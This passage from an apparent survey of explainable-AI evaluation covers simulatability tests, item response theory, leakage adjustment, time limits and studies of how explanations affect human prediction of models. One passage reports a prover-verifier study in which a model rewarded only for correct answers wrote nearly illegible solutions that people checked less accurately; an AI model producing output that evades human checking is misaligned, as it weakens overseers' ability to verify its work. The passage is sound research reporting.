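The questions should cover the range of the model's behaviour. *Position* (Dodge and Burnett, 2020) describes an experiment in which people predicted an AI agent's next action. The agent had trained for 30,000 episodes, but a two-hour session left time for only 14 of its decisions. A sample that small can easily miss rare behaviour. If the bank's model treats 5% of applicants unusually, a random sample of 14 applications has a 49% chance of including none of them. The bank could add such cases deliberately, but the score would no longer estimate how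 often people are right about ordinary applicants.

A question set can also leave out whole kinds of question. Stumpf and colleagues' framework distinguishes what a system did, why it did it, and what it will do next or in other circumstances. Simulatability tests cover only the last of these. The questions people choose to ask can also reveal gaps. Xuan and colleagues let some participants ask a chatbot questions while they looked at an explanation, and a language model classified 77.5% of those questions as going beyond what the explanation could show. A researcher who wrote the question set by looking at the explanation would miss most of these.

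Difficulty matters because a question that everybody gets right, or nobody does, can't show a gain. Dodge and Burnett had both problems. Nearly everyone predicted some of the 14 decisions correctly even without an explanation, and almost nobody predicted certain others correctly even with one. If seven of 14 questions show no gain for these reasons and an explanation adds 20 points on the other seven, the overall gain is only 10 points.

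Examiners have long had tools for this. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) describes how test developers analyse answers from a pilot study to find poor questions. One of their methods, item response theory, models the chance that a given person answers a given question correctly. A common version, which *How Reliable and Stable are Explanations of XAI Methods?* (2024) sets out, uses three numbers for each question:

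P(correct) = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the question separates people of higher and lower ability, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. Suppose an explanation raises everyone's ability by 1, with a = 1 and c = 0.25. On a question whose difficulty matched people's ability beforehand, the share of correct answers rises from 62.5% to about 80%. On a question 4 units easier, it rises from 98.7% to 99.5%. The same improvement in understanding adds about 17 points on one question and less than 1 on the other, which supports Stumpf and colleagues' advice to analyse individual questions instead of adding up the correct answers.

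In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote their own test of whether HR employees and job seekers understood a dashboard about the fairness of a job-matching algorithm, because no validated test existed. Some of the nine questions were about facts, some asked people to predict the system's behaviour, and some asked for an explanation in people's own words. They used a pilot to adjust the difficulty. In the main study, the median score before people used the dashboard was about 40%, which left plenty of room for scores to rise or fall.

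Researchers must also know the right answers. For a question about what the model will do, the bank can find the answer by running the model. "Which two factors mattered most?" is harder, because different fidelity metrics may point to different answers. Xuan and colleagues wanted to test whether people understand explanations, so they generated their chart with SHAP and checked whether people read it correctly. If SHAP had misdescribed the model, a careful reader would still have got full marks, so a high score wouldn't show that anyone understood the model.

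Their "cannot tell" questions don't fit the usability formula either. People with no explanation ought to answer "cannot tell" every time, so the baseline could approach 100%, and almost any explanation would have a negative gain. These questions are good for detecting false inferences, but they should be scored separately.

### What else can distort a score

Subtracting the baseline removes the average effect of what people already knew, but prior knowledge can still change how much an explanation adds. Suppose the bank's model oddly favoured applicants with more open loans. People who know about credit would predict the opposite, and their baseline on questions about loans might fall below 50%. A note that mentioned the quirk would improve their predictions a lot, and would help people with no preconceptions about credit less. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the effect of preconceptions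 on predictions varies from person to person.

People also have expectations about AI in general. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked people to estimate scores on sets of 12 trivia questions. Participants who received no feedback expected an AI to beat them by 3 questions on average, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. The study also uses item response theory, but to model how able people believe an AI to be rather than to score explanations.

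Guessing makes the measured gain from an explanation smaller than the gain in what people know. In the invented example, each question has two possible answers, so someone who knows nothing gets half of them right on average. If people either know an answer or guess at random, a score of 80% means that they knew 60% of the answers, and a score of 55% means that they knew 10%. The short rule therefore raises what people know at 30 seconds by 50 points, although the measured gain is 25. With four possible answers to each question, the same knowledge would produce scores of 70% and 32.5%, a gain of 37.5 points. An "I don't know" option discourages guessing but can lower the scores of cautious people. Two of Verheyden and colleagues' participants lost points through hesitancy, although their answers were otherwise insightful.

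An explanation that gives away the model's output inflates the measured gain. Pruthi and colleagues describe a "Trojan" explanation that highlights the first word of a text if the model's output is 0 and the second word if it is 1. Anyone who works out the code can name every output without learning how the model works. This can happen in real evaluations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), an "explanation" that only named the predicted category beat every method tested when the category labels were anonymous.

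Hase, Zhang and colleagues correct for leakage by checking whether an observer can name the output from the explanation alone. They work out the gain separately for the cases that leak and the cases that don't, then average the two:

leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (gain on leaking cases + gain on other cases)

If 80 of the bank's 100 notes leak the answer and produce a gain of 30 points, while the other 20 produce none, the plain gain is 24 points and the adjusted score is 15. Hase, Zhang and colleagues don't regard a leak as a fault in the explanation. They estimate that explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

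Pruthi and colleagues' stricter remedy is to provide explanations while the learner studies and remove them before the test. With human participants, this partly tests memory, which would lower the long rule's score more than the short one's. Whether to remove the explanation depends on how people will use it. The applicant will have her letter in front of her when she decides what to do, so a test of the letter should leave it in view. A loan officer who is supposed to learn how the model behaves and then work without notes should take the test without them.

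People can also learn from the test itself. When Kelly and colleagues told participants the actual scores after each set of trivia questions, people adjusted their estimates mainly over the first four to six sets. Dodge and Burnett saw no such improvement over their 14 decisions, perhaps because there were too few. Habits can carry over too. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, switched a timer on and off during a session and found that people who had worked with the timer behaved much the same after it was switched off. The bank therefore couldn't test the same people at 30 seconds and then at 120, and would need six separate groups to fill in the invented table.

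Verheyden and colleagues gave people the same test before and after they used the dashboard, and the median score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%. Some of this small rise may have come from seeing the questions twice, but the study had no second group that took both tests without the dashboard to measure that effect.

Even a sound question set may give different results each time it is used. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) uses three reliability checks from measurement theory: repeating the measurement, comparing results across subsets of the data, and comparing different raters. Repetition works badly with people because they remember the questions, but a researcher can still compare their scores on two halves of the set. For written answers, researchers also need to check whether markers agree. In Verheyden and colleagues' study, two researchers independently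 marked a tenth of the answers and reached an agreement of 0.728, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. None of these checks detects leakage, which could inflate every score by the same amount each time.

### Fixing a standard

Researchers could avoid much of this variety by agreeing on the settings. A standard might specify 200 adults with no technical training, 30 questions and 60 seconds per question. Each explanation of the bank's model would then have one usability score, and two laboratories could compare their results. Verheyden and colleagues call for standardisation, warning that scores from different questionnaires of this kind aren't comparable. Deletion tests also need agreed settings, so this weakness isn't unique to usability.

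Some parts of a standard already exist. Stumpf and colleagues describe a scheme by Speith and others that sets out six levels of skill for studies to test, with the aim of making results more comparable. Xuan and colleagues based their questions on the XAI Question Bank, which several other evaluations have also used. A question such as "If this feature increased while the others stayed the same, would the score go up or down?" can move from loans to house prices with little rewording. But its difficulty will change, because it depends on the model and on what people know about the subject. A 25-point gain for a loan model may therefore not represent the same improvement in understanding as a 25-point gain for a medical model.

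A standard also loses information about every setting it excludes. If it allowed 30 seconds per question, the bank would choose the short rule, although applicants who read their letters at home would do better with the long one. Pruthi and colleagues suggest averaging over a range of learners and amounts of training, and the bank could average over time limits in the same way. An equal average of its two limits gives the short rule 23.5 points and the long rule 20, but the long rule scores higher if the 120-second condition gets more than about 61% of the weight. The right weights depend on how long applicants spend on their letters, so a standard for all explanations can't specify them.

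The choice of questions involves the same loss. Liao and colleagues point out that simulatability tests don't capture whether people can tell when a model is likely to be wrong, which people often need to know when they use the model to make decisions. An explanation could therefore do well on a standard set of prediction questions and still help people little with their decisions.

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, doubt that any single formula will work, because results from studies with people tend not to hold in other settings. They want researchers to test the components of explanation systems separately, each in a well-defined context, and collect the results in a shared library. The library would have one entry for the short rule at 30 seconds and another at 120, and a bank could look for the entry closest to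 its own applicants.

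## Experiments that time people's answers

In the invented example where a short rule works better at 30 seconds and a long rule works better at 120, the bank enforces a time limit. A researcher can instead let people take as long as they like and record their times. The two methods measure different things, and much of what researchers know about explanations and time comes from the second.

### Alien diets and alien medicines

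Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran six experiments to test which kinds of complexity make an explanation hard to use. In three, people read rules about what an alien likes to eat, and in the other three, rules about which medicines suit it. One rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if the alien is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. People had no prior beliefs about aliens to rely on, and they couldn't generalise from one question to the next because each concerned a different alien. A list on the screen showed which foods and drugs belonged to each category, such as grains or antibiotics.

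The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble rules a machine learning system might produce. The rules were the system's entire reasoning, so their fidelity was perfect by design and only their usability could vary. The study had no group without an explanation, but such a group could only have guessed.

In both the food and medicine settings, one experiment varied the length of the rules, another varied the number of new concepts in them, and a third varied how often the same condition appeared. A new concept is a combination of conditions that appears more than once in the rules. For example, the bank might define "stretched" as "two missed payments or three open loans" and then refuse anyone who is stretched and under 25. It could also write out the combination each time instead of naming it.

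Every participant answered three types of question with the rules in view:

- **Simulation:** what would you recommend for this alien?
- **Verification:** would this recommendation satisfy the alien?
- **Counterfactual:** if one fact about the alien changed, would that change whether the recommendation satisfies it?

Lage and colleagues recorded how long participants took to give each answer, whether it was right, and how hard they found the explanation to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). They told participants to put accuracy first and speed second.

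Each figure in the table is their estimate of the extra seconds per line, term, concept or repetition, multiplied by the range they tested. The times come from correct answers only.

| Change to the rules | Extra time, food | Extra time, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 new concept to 5 | 24 seconds | 24 seconds |
| From 2 lines to 10 | 8 seconds | 9 seconds |
| From 2 terms per recommendation to 5 | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
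| From 2 appearances of each condition to 5 | 3 seconds | 6 seconds |

Lage and colleagues summarise these effects as about 20 seconds for new concepts, about 10 for length and no more than a few for repetition, whose effect was not statistically significant. They write that length had a significant effect only for food, but their results list the smaller p-values under medicine, so they may have swapped the labels. The estimates are in the same direction for both.

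People also answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when a combination of conditions was written out each time than when it was given a name. This is surprising, since programmers and lawyers define terms partly to make long texts easier to follow. Lage and colleagues suggest that putting a definition on a separate line may make the rules harder to scan. If so, highlighting the relevant conditions might remove the difference.

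Verification questions took 4 to 16 seconds longer than simulation questions, and counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer. People may have first worked out what the rules recommended and then done the extra step. They mostly rated the slower questions as harder, with counterfactual questions up to a point harder on the five-point scale. But the participants were crowd workers, who earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so they may have disliked slow questions.

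None of the changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they asked people to be both accurate and fast. Someone who finds the rules difficult can keep reading until the answer is clear, and so takes longer to answer instead of making more mistakes. Counterfactual questions did produce more mistakes than simulation questions, so taking longer didn't fully compensate for difficulty.

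Another reason may be that the researchers analysed only people who had passed a set of practice questions. This excluded more than half of the recruits and, as the researchers acknowledge, may have raised accuracy, leaving less room for differences. The accuracy results also don't rule out an effect. Going from two terms per recommendation to five cut the estimated odds of a correct answer by about 30% for food and 33% for medicine, but neither estimate was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

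### Why a recorded time can't stand in for a deadline

Lage and colleagues expected that these differences in response time would become differences in accuracy under a time limit. In their pilot studies, accuracy was much lower when they asked people to answer quickly or within a limit, and people tended to answer just as time was running out. But they don't report which explanations had the largest drop in accuracy, and their main results can't show this either.

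Imagine that the bank tests two versions of its note without a limit. Both have an average time of 60 seconds and an accuracy of 90%, so a report of the two averages would treat them as equal. With note A, everyone takes between 50 and 70 seconds. With note B, half the people see the point in 20 seconds and the other half need 100. If people who run out of time guess between two answers, the expected accuracy at a deadline is

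accuracy at the limit = F × a + (1 − F) × g

where F is the share of people who finish in time, a is their accuracy, and g is the accuracy of a guess.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time without a limit | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Accuracy without a limit | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy with a 45-second limit | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy with a 75-second limit | 90% | 70% |

The bank should choose note B for the shorter limit and note A for the longer one, but it can't tell this from the averages. It could do better by looking at every recorded time, but the formula would still depend on people reading at the same pace with a deadline as without one. People usually hurry or skip parts when they see a timer.

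Recorded times are also hard to interpret, because people can be slow or fast for different reasons. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to work out a game-playing agent's goal from different explanations, and found that those who took longer were not significantly more accurate. Some of the slower people may have been thinking carefully, while others were confused.

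Fast answers can also be a sign of over-reliance on a model. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, clinicians who agreed with a model took a median of 38 seconds per case with an explanation and 48 seconds without one. The researchers interpret this as over-reliance, though it would be a benefit if the explanation had helped clinicians check the model's advice. Clinicians who disagreed with the model took 84 seconds with an explanation and 61 without, but that difference was not statistically significant. The explanations came with cases six to ten, so practice may account for some of the faster agreement if people worked through the cases in order.

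### The extra time for Structured Attention Graphs

A Structured Attention Graph explains an image classifier by showing several small sets of image patches, each enough for the classifier to recognise the object. It also shows how far the classifier's confidence falls as patches disappear. Lago and colleagues cite these graphs as an example of explanations that can overwhelm people, and report that participants spent 140% more time with them.

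*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that people spent 140% more time with an early version of its explanation graphs than with no explanation, and did no better. The developers noticed that people spent much of this time matching patches between the question and the graph, so they added interactive arrows that pointed to similar images. The arrows cut the time by 30%, which still left it 70% higher than with ordinary heatmaps, which took no longer than having no explanation. With the improved version, accuracy rose from 57% to 86%.

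*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) reports the original experiment. Sixty students saw two partly covered versions of each of ten images and predicted which one the classifier would recognise with more confidence. They answered each question first without an explanation and then with either a graph or one of two kinds of heatmap. The average score was 8.6 out of 10 with the graphs, and 5.4 and 5.3 with the heatmaps. Another group, who used graphs without the interactive feature, took longer and scored lower than people with the full version, but still did better than the heatmap groups. That result is hard to reconcile with the later account of an early version that didn't help, unless the two designs differed in other ways.

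The students had no time limit, so nobody knows how the graph group would have scored in the time the heatmap groups took. A strict deadline could have shrunk the graphs' advantage but probably wouldn't have reversed it, because the heatmap groups scored barely above the 5 out of 10 expected from guessing, and students who ran out of time with a graph could still have guessed.

### Checking solutions in 45 seconds

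In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether training a language model to get the right answers makes its written solutions harder to check. They showed 75 people school maths problems with solutions written by a model, and gave them 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. Participants couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper, and were told to guess if they ran out of time. They made 15,983 judgements in total.

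When the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, although the final answers were usually right. People judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than those the model wrote before this training. The researchers then tried a second kind of training, in which the model had to write solutions that a smaller model, trained to spot wrong ones, would accept. Over successive rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as at the start, and the model solved many more problems, though still fewer than the model trained only for correct answers.

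So differences between texts can affect people's accuracy when they have a time limit, as Lage and colleagues predicted. But everyone had 45 seconds, and participants were told that this might be too short to read everything. Some of the fall in accuracy may have come from the length of the solutions, in which case the fall might be smaller with a three-minute limit. The experiment also tested whether people could tell that a solution was right, not whether they understood how the model had reached it, and Kirchner and colleagues treat these as separate properties.

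In their pilot study, ten people judged solutions over a month and always saw those from earlier rounds of training first. Any change in their accuracy could therefore have come from practice or fatigue instead of from the solutions. In the main experiment, the researchers assigned solutions at random and limited each person to four hours of work.

### Advice under time pressure

Swaroop and colleagues adapted the alien medicine task to study how people use advice from an AI. In their second experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Half of the conditions had timers on the screen, including one that suggested spending at most 60 seconds on each alien. This timer turned red at zero, but people could carry on. The AI's advice always came with an explanation, and some people had to give their own answer before seeing the advice. The best medicine scored 1,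 a second-best one scored 0.5 and a wrong one scored 0.

| Help from the AI | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds, no timer | Seconds, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 |
| Advice straight away | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 |

Compared with no help, advice shown straight away raised scores by 0.11 without a timer and 0.23 with one. The gain about doubled under time pressure, but this doesn't show that people understood the explanations better, because someone in a hurry could do reasonably well by copying the AI, whose own average score was 0.70. When the AI's advice was wrong or second-best, people followed it 59% of the time with a timer and 41% without. The increase in the gain is also uncertain, because it is only about 1.7 times its standard error. No group saw advice without an explanation, so the experiment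 can't separate the effects of the two.

Changing when people see the advice may help some of them. Swaroop and colleagues did a further analysis of a group that saw a mixture of formats under time pressure. On hard questions, participants in this group who tended to follow bad advice scored 55% when the advice came straight away and 70% when they had to answer first.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) compared AI advice with and without explanations. They asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right half the time. One group saw only the advice, another also saw the important words highlighted by LIME, and a third also saw reasons written by ChatGPT. Participants earned a bonus for any correct answer on some reviews, but on others only if they answered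 correctly within 30 seconds.

The time limit slightly lowered accuracy overall. It most impaired people's use of advice that came with written reasons, making them worse both at accepting good advice and at rejecting bad advice. The time limit's effect therefore depended on the type of explanation, though Haduong and Smith don't report a reversal like the one in the invented example. Each person worked both with and without the deadline, so some of their hurry may have carried over into the untimed work and made the measured effect smaller.

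People averaged 20 seconds per review under the 30-second limit and 30 seconds when they had no deadline. Haduong and Smith attribute the worse performance under the limit to rushing. An average below the limit is partly to be expected, because people have to leave a margin to finish nearly every question in time. But it means that a test with a 30-second limit doesn't measure what people can do with 30 seconds of reading.

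Time pressure can also affect how well people use ordinary factual information. *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?* asked people to choose between medications after reading about their benefits and side effects in different formats. Time pressure multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 0.30. If 90% of people would have chosen correctly without time pressure, about 73% would have done so with it. People under time pressure also knew less about the medications afterwards.

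But removing a time limit doesn't always help. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* tested whether heatmaps over CVs helped people use an AI's advice about job applicants. Participants had 60 seconds to view each CV, and many complained of time pressure. The researchers repeated the experiment with 143 new participants and no limit, and the heatmaps still made no difference. Comparing scores directly between the two versions would be risky because different people took part, but lack of time was evidently not the main reason the heatmaps failed.

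### An experiment with several limits

To find out whether one explanation becomes more useful than another as people get more time, a researcher needs to assign both the explanation and the time limit at random. The bank could test its short rule, its long rule and no explanation at 15, 30, 60 and 120 seconds, which makes 12 groups. Adding an unlimited condition would make 15 and show how much the time limits hurt people's performance. Each person would be in only one group, because Swaroop and colleagues found that habits formed while working with a timer persist after it is removed.

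Psychologists already run experiments like this on other tasks. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, 60 students judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The researchers randomly gave each student a time limit of one, two or four seconds and kept it the same for all 200 pairs.

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) explains an image classifier's output with a simple line drawing, such as the few strokes that make a face look surprised. Zhang and colleagues tested whether people under time constraints could recall the relevant concepts from an explanation and work out what the AI had concluded. People interpreted the drawings faster than heatmaps. The researchers designed the drawings for quick, intuitive reading, whereas a loan applicant needs time to work through a list of rules, so her time limit should cover both reading and answering.

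The bank would have to choose its time limits carefully, because longer limits will add little if nearly everyone finishes both rules in 15 seconds, and all the groups will be close to guessing if nobody can finish either rule in 120 seconds. A small pilot without a limit would show the range of times people need. Participants should also know their limit in advance and practise with it, since someone who expects two minutes will read differently from someone who expects 15 seconds.

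The timer should stop people from answering late, which the timers in Swaroop and colleagues' experiments did not do. The bank must also decide how to treat unanswered questions. Suppose 40% of people can finish the long rule in 30 seconds and get 95% of their answers right. The group's accuracy is 68% if the others have to guess between two options, and 38% if the bank counts their blanks as wrong. Either method is defensible, but the bank should use the same one for every group and report how many people ran out of time.

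The main result would be a curve for each rule, showing how many percentage points it adds over no explanation at each time limit. The bank could then test whether the gap between the curves changes as the limit gets longer. Comparing the rules separately at each limit is not enough, because the difference could be significant at 30 seconds and not at 120 even if the true difference were the same. To establish a reversal, the bank would need good evidence that the short rule is better at one limit and the long rule at another.

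## Experiments that ask people to predict a model

Most of the evidence on whether explanations help people predict a model comes from experiments without strict time limits. These experiments are simpler, but participants can still predict correctly by using common sense or guessing instead of using the explanation. Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 study to separate these causes.

They tested 32 trained undergraduates, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some returned for a second test with different data and a different kind of explanation, and the researchers ended up with 39 usable tests and 2,166 predictions. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used census records to classify people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. Each participant worked with one of five kinds of explanation:

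- LIME gave a weight to each of five words or facts.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output would very probably stay the same.
- The decision boundary method showed a series of small edits that eventually changed the output.
- The prototype method showed the most similar known case. It needs a model built to work by such comparisons, so nobody can simply add it to an existing one.
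- The composite combined the other four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted the outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and its output, predicted the output for an altered version, and then repeated the task with an explanation of the original case.

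### Four controls

Hase and Bansal never showed people explanations of the cases they were tested on, because those explanations could reveal the answers. They also measured everyone's accuracy on the same questions before showing any explanations. They knew of no earlier test of this kind with such a baseline.

As a third control, they balanced the cases so that the model was right on half and wrong on half. The film model was right about 81% of the time overall, so without balancing, someone who ignored the model and judged every review correctly would have predicted about 81% of its outputs.

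Finally, participants had to answer every question. Suppose a rule covers ten of the bank's 100 applicants, and people get nine of those ten right. Their accuracy is 90% if they can skip the other 90 applicants, but about 54% if they have to guess between two answers for each. Letting people skip would therefore favour explanations that cover very few cases.

Balancing shows people a model that is wrong half the time, unlike the one they would use in practice, so the scores don't estimate how well they would predict ordinary cases. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) deals with common sense differently, by adding weak models whose outputs differ a lot from what people would expect. It reports that such conditions can change a study's conclusions. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), which used the same before-and-after procedure, participants already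 predicted the model well without explanations, which left little room for improvement.

The four controls don't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of practice. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but by the second round of the forward test, people had also studied the same 16 cases twice and seen the same questions before. A group that repeated everything without explanations would have shown how much practice adds. Practice probably added little, since most scores hardly changed.

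### Two clear gains among 20 comparisons

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw explanations. The first two columns of figures and the last two divide the same answers differently. The number after each ± sign gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
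|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | **11.3 ± 8.8** | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two gains were clearly above zero. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 points, and prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.53 points. The confidence intervals extend roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so most of the other comparisons are inconclusive. Anchor's effect on the income data, for instance, could be anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 14. The study therefore doesn't show that the other explanations are useless.

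The evidence for the two clear gains is also weaker than it looks. If no explanation had any effect, 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would still produce one significant result on average. The two gains had p-values of 0.014 and 0.032, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for 20 tests.

One question shows how an explanation can be accurate without helping people predict the output. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the output became negative. After seeing explanations, people predicted the new output correctly in only 7 of 13 cases. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" made a positive output very likely, but the rule did not cover sentences without that word. LIME gave each of the three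 replaced words a weight below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, so its explanation did not indicate that replacing them would change the output.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports a similar before-and-after test of explanations that a language model wrote about its own answers. In the test, 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a changed version. With the explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a gain that could be due to chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

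The gain also varied with how the researchers had changed the question. Explanations raised accuracy by 6 points when the researchers added background facts and lowered it by 2 points when another language model wrote the new question, but these differences amount to only a few answers each. When the new question reversed an assumption in the original, people got only 36% right without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than guessing. One participant pointed out that the explanation depended on conditions that the new question had changed, much as Anchor's rule depended on the word "bittersweet".

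### Explanations made of random numbers

An explanation might also change people's answers merely by being on the screen. Medical researchers control for this kind of effect by giving some patients a placebo, and Dinu, Bigham and Kolter did something similar in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020). They showed 796 people explanations of two models that estimated prices for Airbnb listings, and asked which model would be more accurate. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The New York model was the right choice because the researchers scored both models on New York listings.

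One group saw SHAP attributions. Two others saw the weights of simple linear models, one fitted with ridge and the other with lasso, which are both methods that keep weights small. The placebo group saw bars of random length. All four explanations used the same style of chart, and each person made ten choices.

| Explanation | Correct, 19 features | Correct, with 8 more features | Correct overall |
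|---|---|---|---|
| Random (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |

Random bars contain no information about the models, so the placebo group should have scored about 50%, but with the additional features it scored 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose whichever model had the smaller displayed error on each listing. That strategy would have been right for five of the ten listings in the first version and six of the ten in the second, almost exactly matching the scores.

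SHAP's score of 69.5% was 19.5 points better than a coin toss but only 9.3 points better than the placebo, random bars. In the same version, the ridge weights did 13.5 points worse than random bars, although they were a perfectly faithful description of a simple model. Part of the difference between methods may come from the models, since SHAP explained a separate model whereas the ridge and lasso weights were the models.

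How easy a listing was to judge also mattered more than almost any feature of the explanation, so a study with ten other listings might have produced a different ranking.

Choosing the better of two models is a different task from predicting what one will do. Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features displayed affected people's choices, although earlier work had found that people predict a model more easily when it has few features. They take this as a reason to doubt that simulatability can stand in for interpretability in general. The two studies differed in too many ways to settle the question, but other researchers have compared prediction with other tasks within a single experiment.

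### Predicting apartment prices

The earlier work was by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who ran four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that fits on one line:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, this gives $840,000.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. One group saw how the model calculated each apartment's price, and another saw only the price. Two more groups saw an eight-feature version of the model, with or without the calculation, and a fifth had no model. For the ordinary apartments in the test, the two versions gave the same price after rounding. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers assigned people to groups at random. Apart from chance, any differences among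 the four groups with a model must therefore come from how it was presented. For each apartment, participants guessed the model's price, saw it, and then gave their own estimate.

People who saw the two-feature calculation guessed the model's output more accurately than the other groups. Those who saw the eight-feature calculation did worst, behind even people who saw no calculation. Showing people how the model worked could therefore help or hinder them, depending on how much they had to take in.

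Being able to predict the model better did not help people use it better. On the ordinary apartments, people would have made smaller errors on average if they had copied the model's output instead of adjusting it. But those who saw the two-feature model's calculation departed from its output about as much as those who saw the eight-feature model's output without its calculation. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, produced the same result.

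The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far the model's output changed each person's mind:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's output − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees an output of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway towards the output, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-feature calculation and people who saw only the eight-feature model's results.

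The researchers also included apartments for which the model's output was far too high. One had 726 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's output was about $1.5 million, including $1.05 million for the bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the calculation stayed closer to this excessive price than people who couldn't. Another odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model's output was $1.19 million. People with no model estimated its price better than people with any model.

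In the third experiment, seeing the calculation made no difference to how well people corrected such errors. Unlike before, participants in this experiment estimated every price before they learned that there would be a model.

### The test of information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons why showing people a model's calculation might make its errors harder to catch. The extra information might overload people, so that they fail to notice an odd apartment, or they might anchor, staying close to a number they already have in mind. In the first two experiments, people gave their own price while their guess of the model's output was still on the screen. Those who understood the two-feature model had guessed its excessive output quite accurately, so the number in front of them was too high, while those who couldn't see the calculation often assumed that the model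 would allow for the strange layout and guessed lower. If people did anchor on their guesses, then predicting the model accurately made them worse at correcting it.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step. It used only the two-feature model, with its calculation either shown or hidden. Half of the participants also saw a message in red telling them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the calculation again stayed closer to the model's excessive prices, so anchoring on a guess of the output can't be the whole cause. With the message, the difference disappeared for one odd apartment and was no longer statistically significant for the other.

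The researchers consider this consistent with information overload, but it also fits other explanations. The message identified exactly what to notice, so it would have helped people no matter what had distracted them. If the amount of information were the problem, eight visible weights should have done more harm than two, but in the first experiment the number of features had no clear effect on how people priced the three-bathroom apartment. People may instead have concluded from the calculation that bathrooms are worth $350,000 each. Researchers could test this by showing people an equally long calculation that gives bathrooms little weight.

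### Editing a review to change the output

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) compares predicting a model with manipulating it. In the study, 173 crowd workers worked with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People can tell the two apart only about 60% of the time, so participants had few reliable beliefs of their own to draw on.

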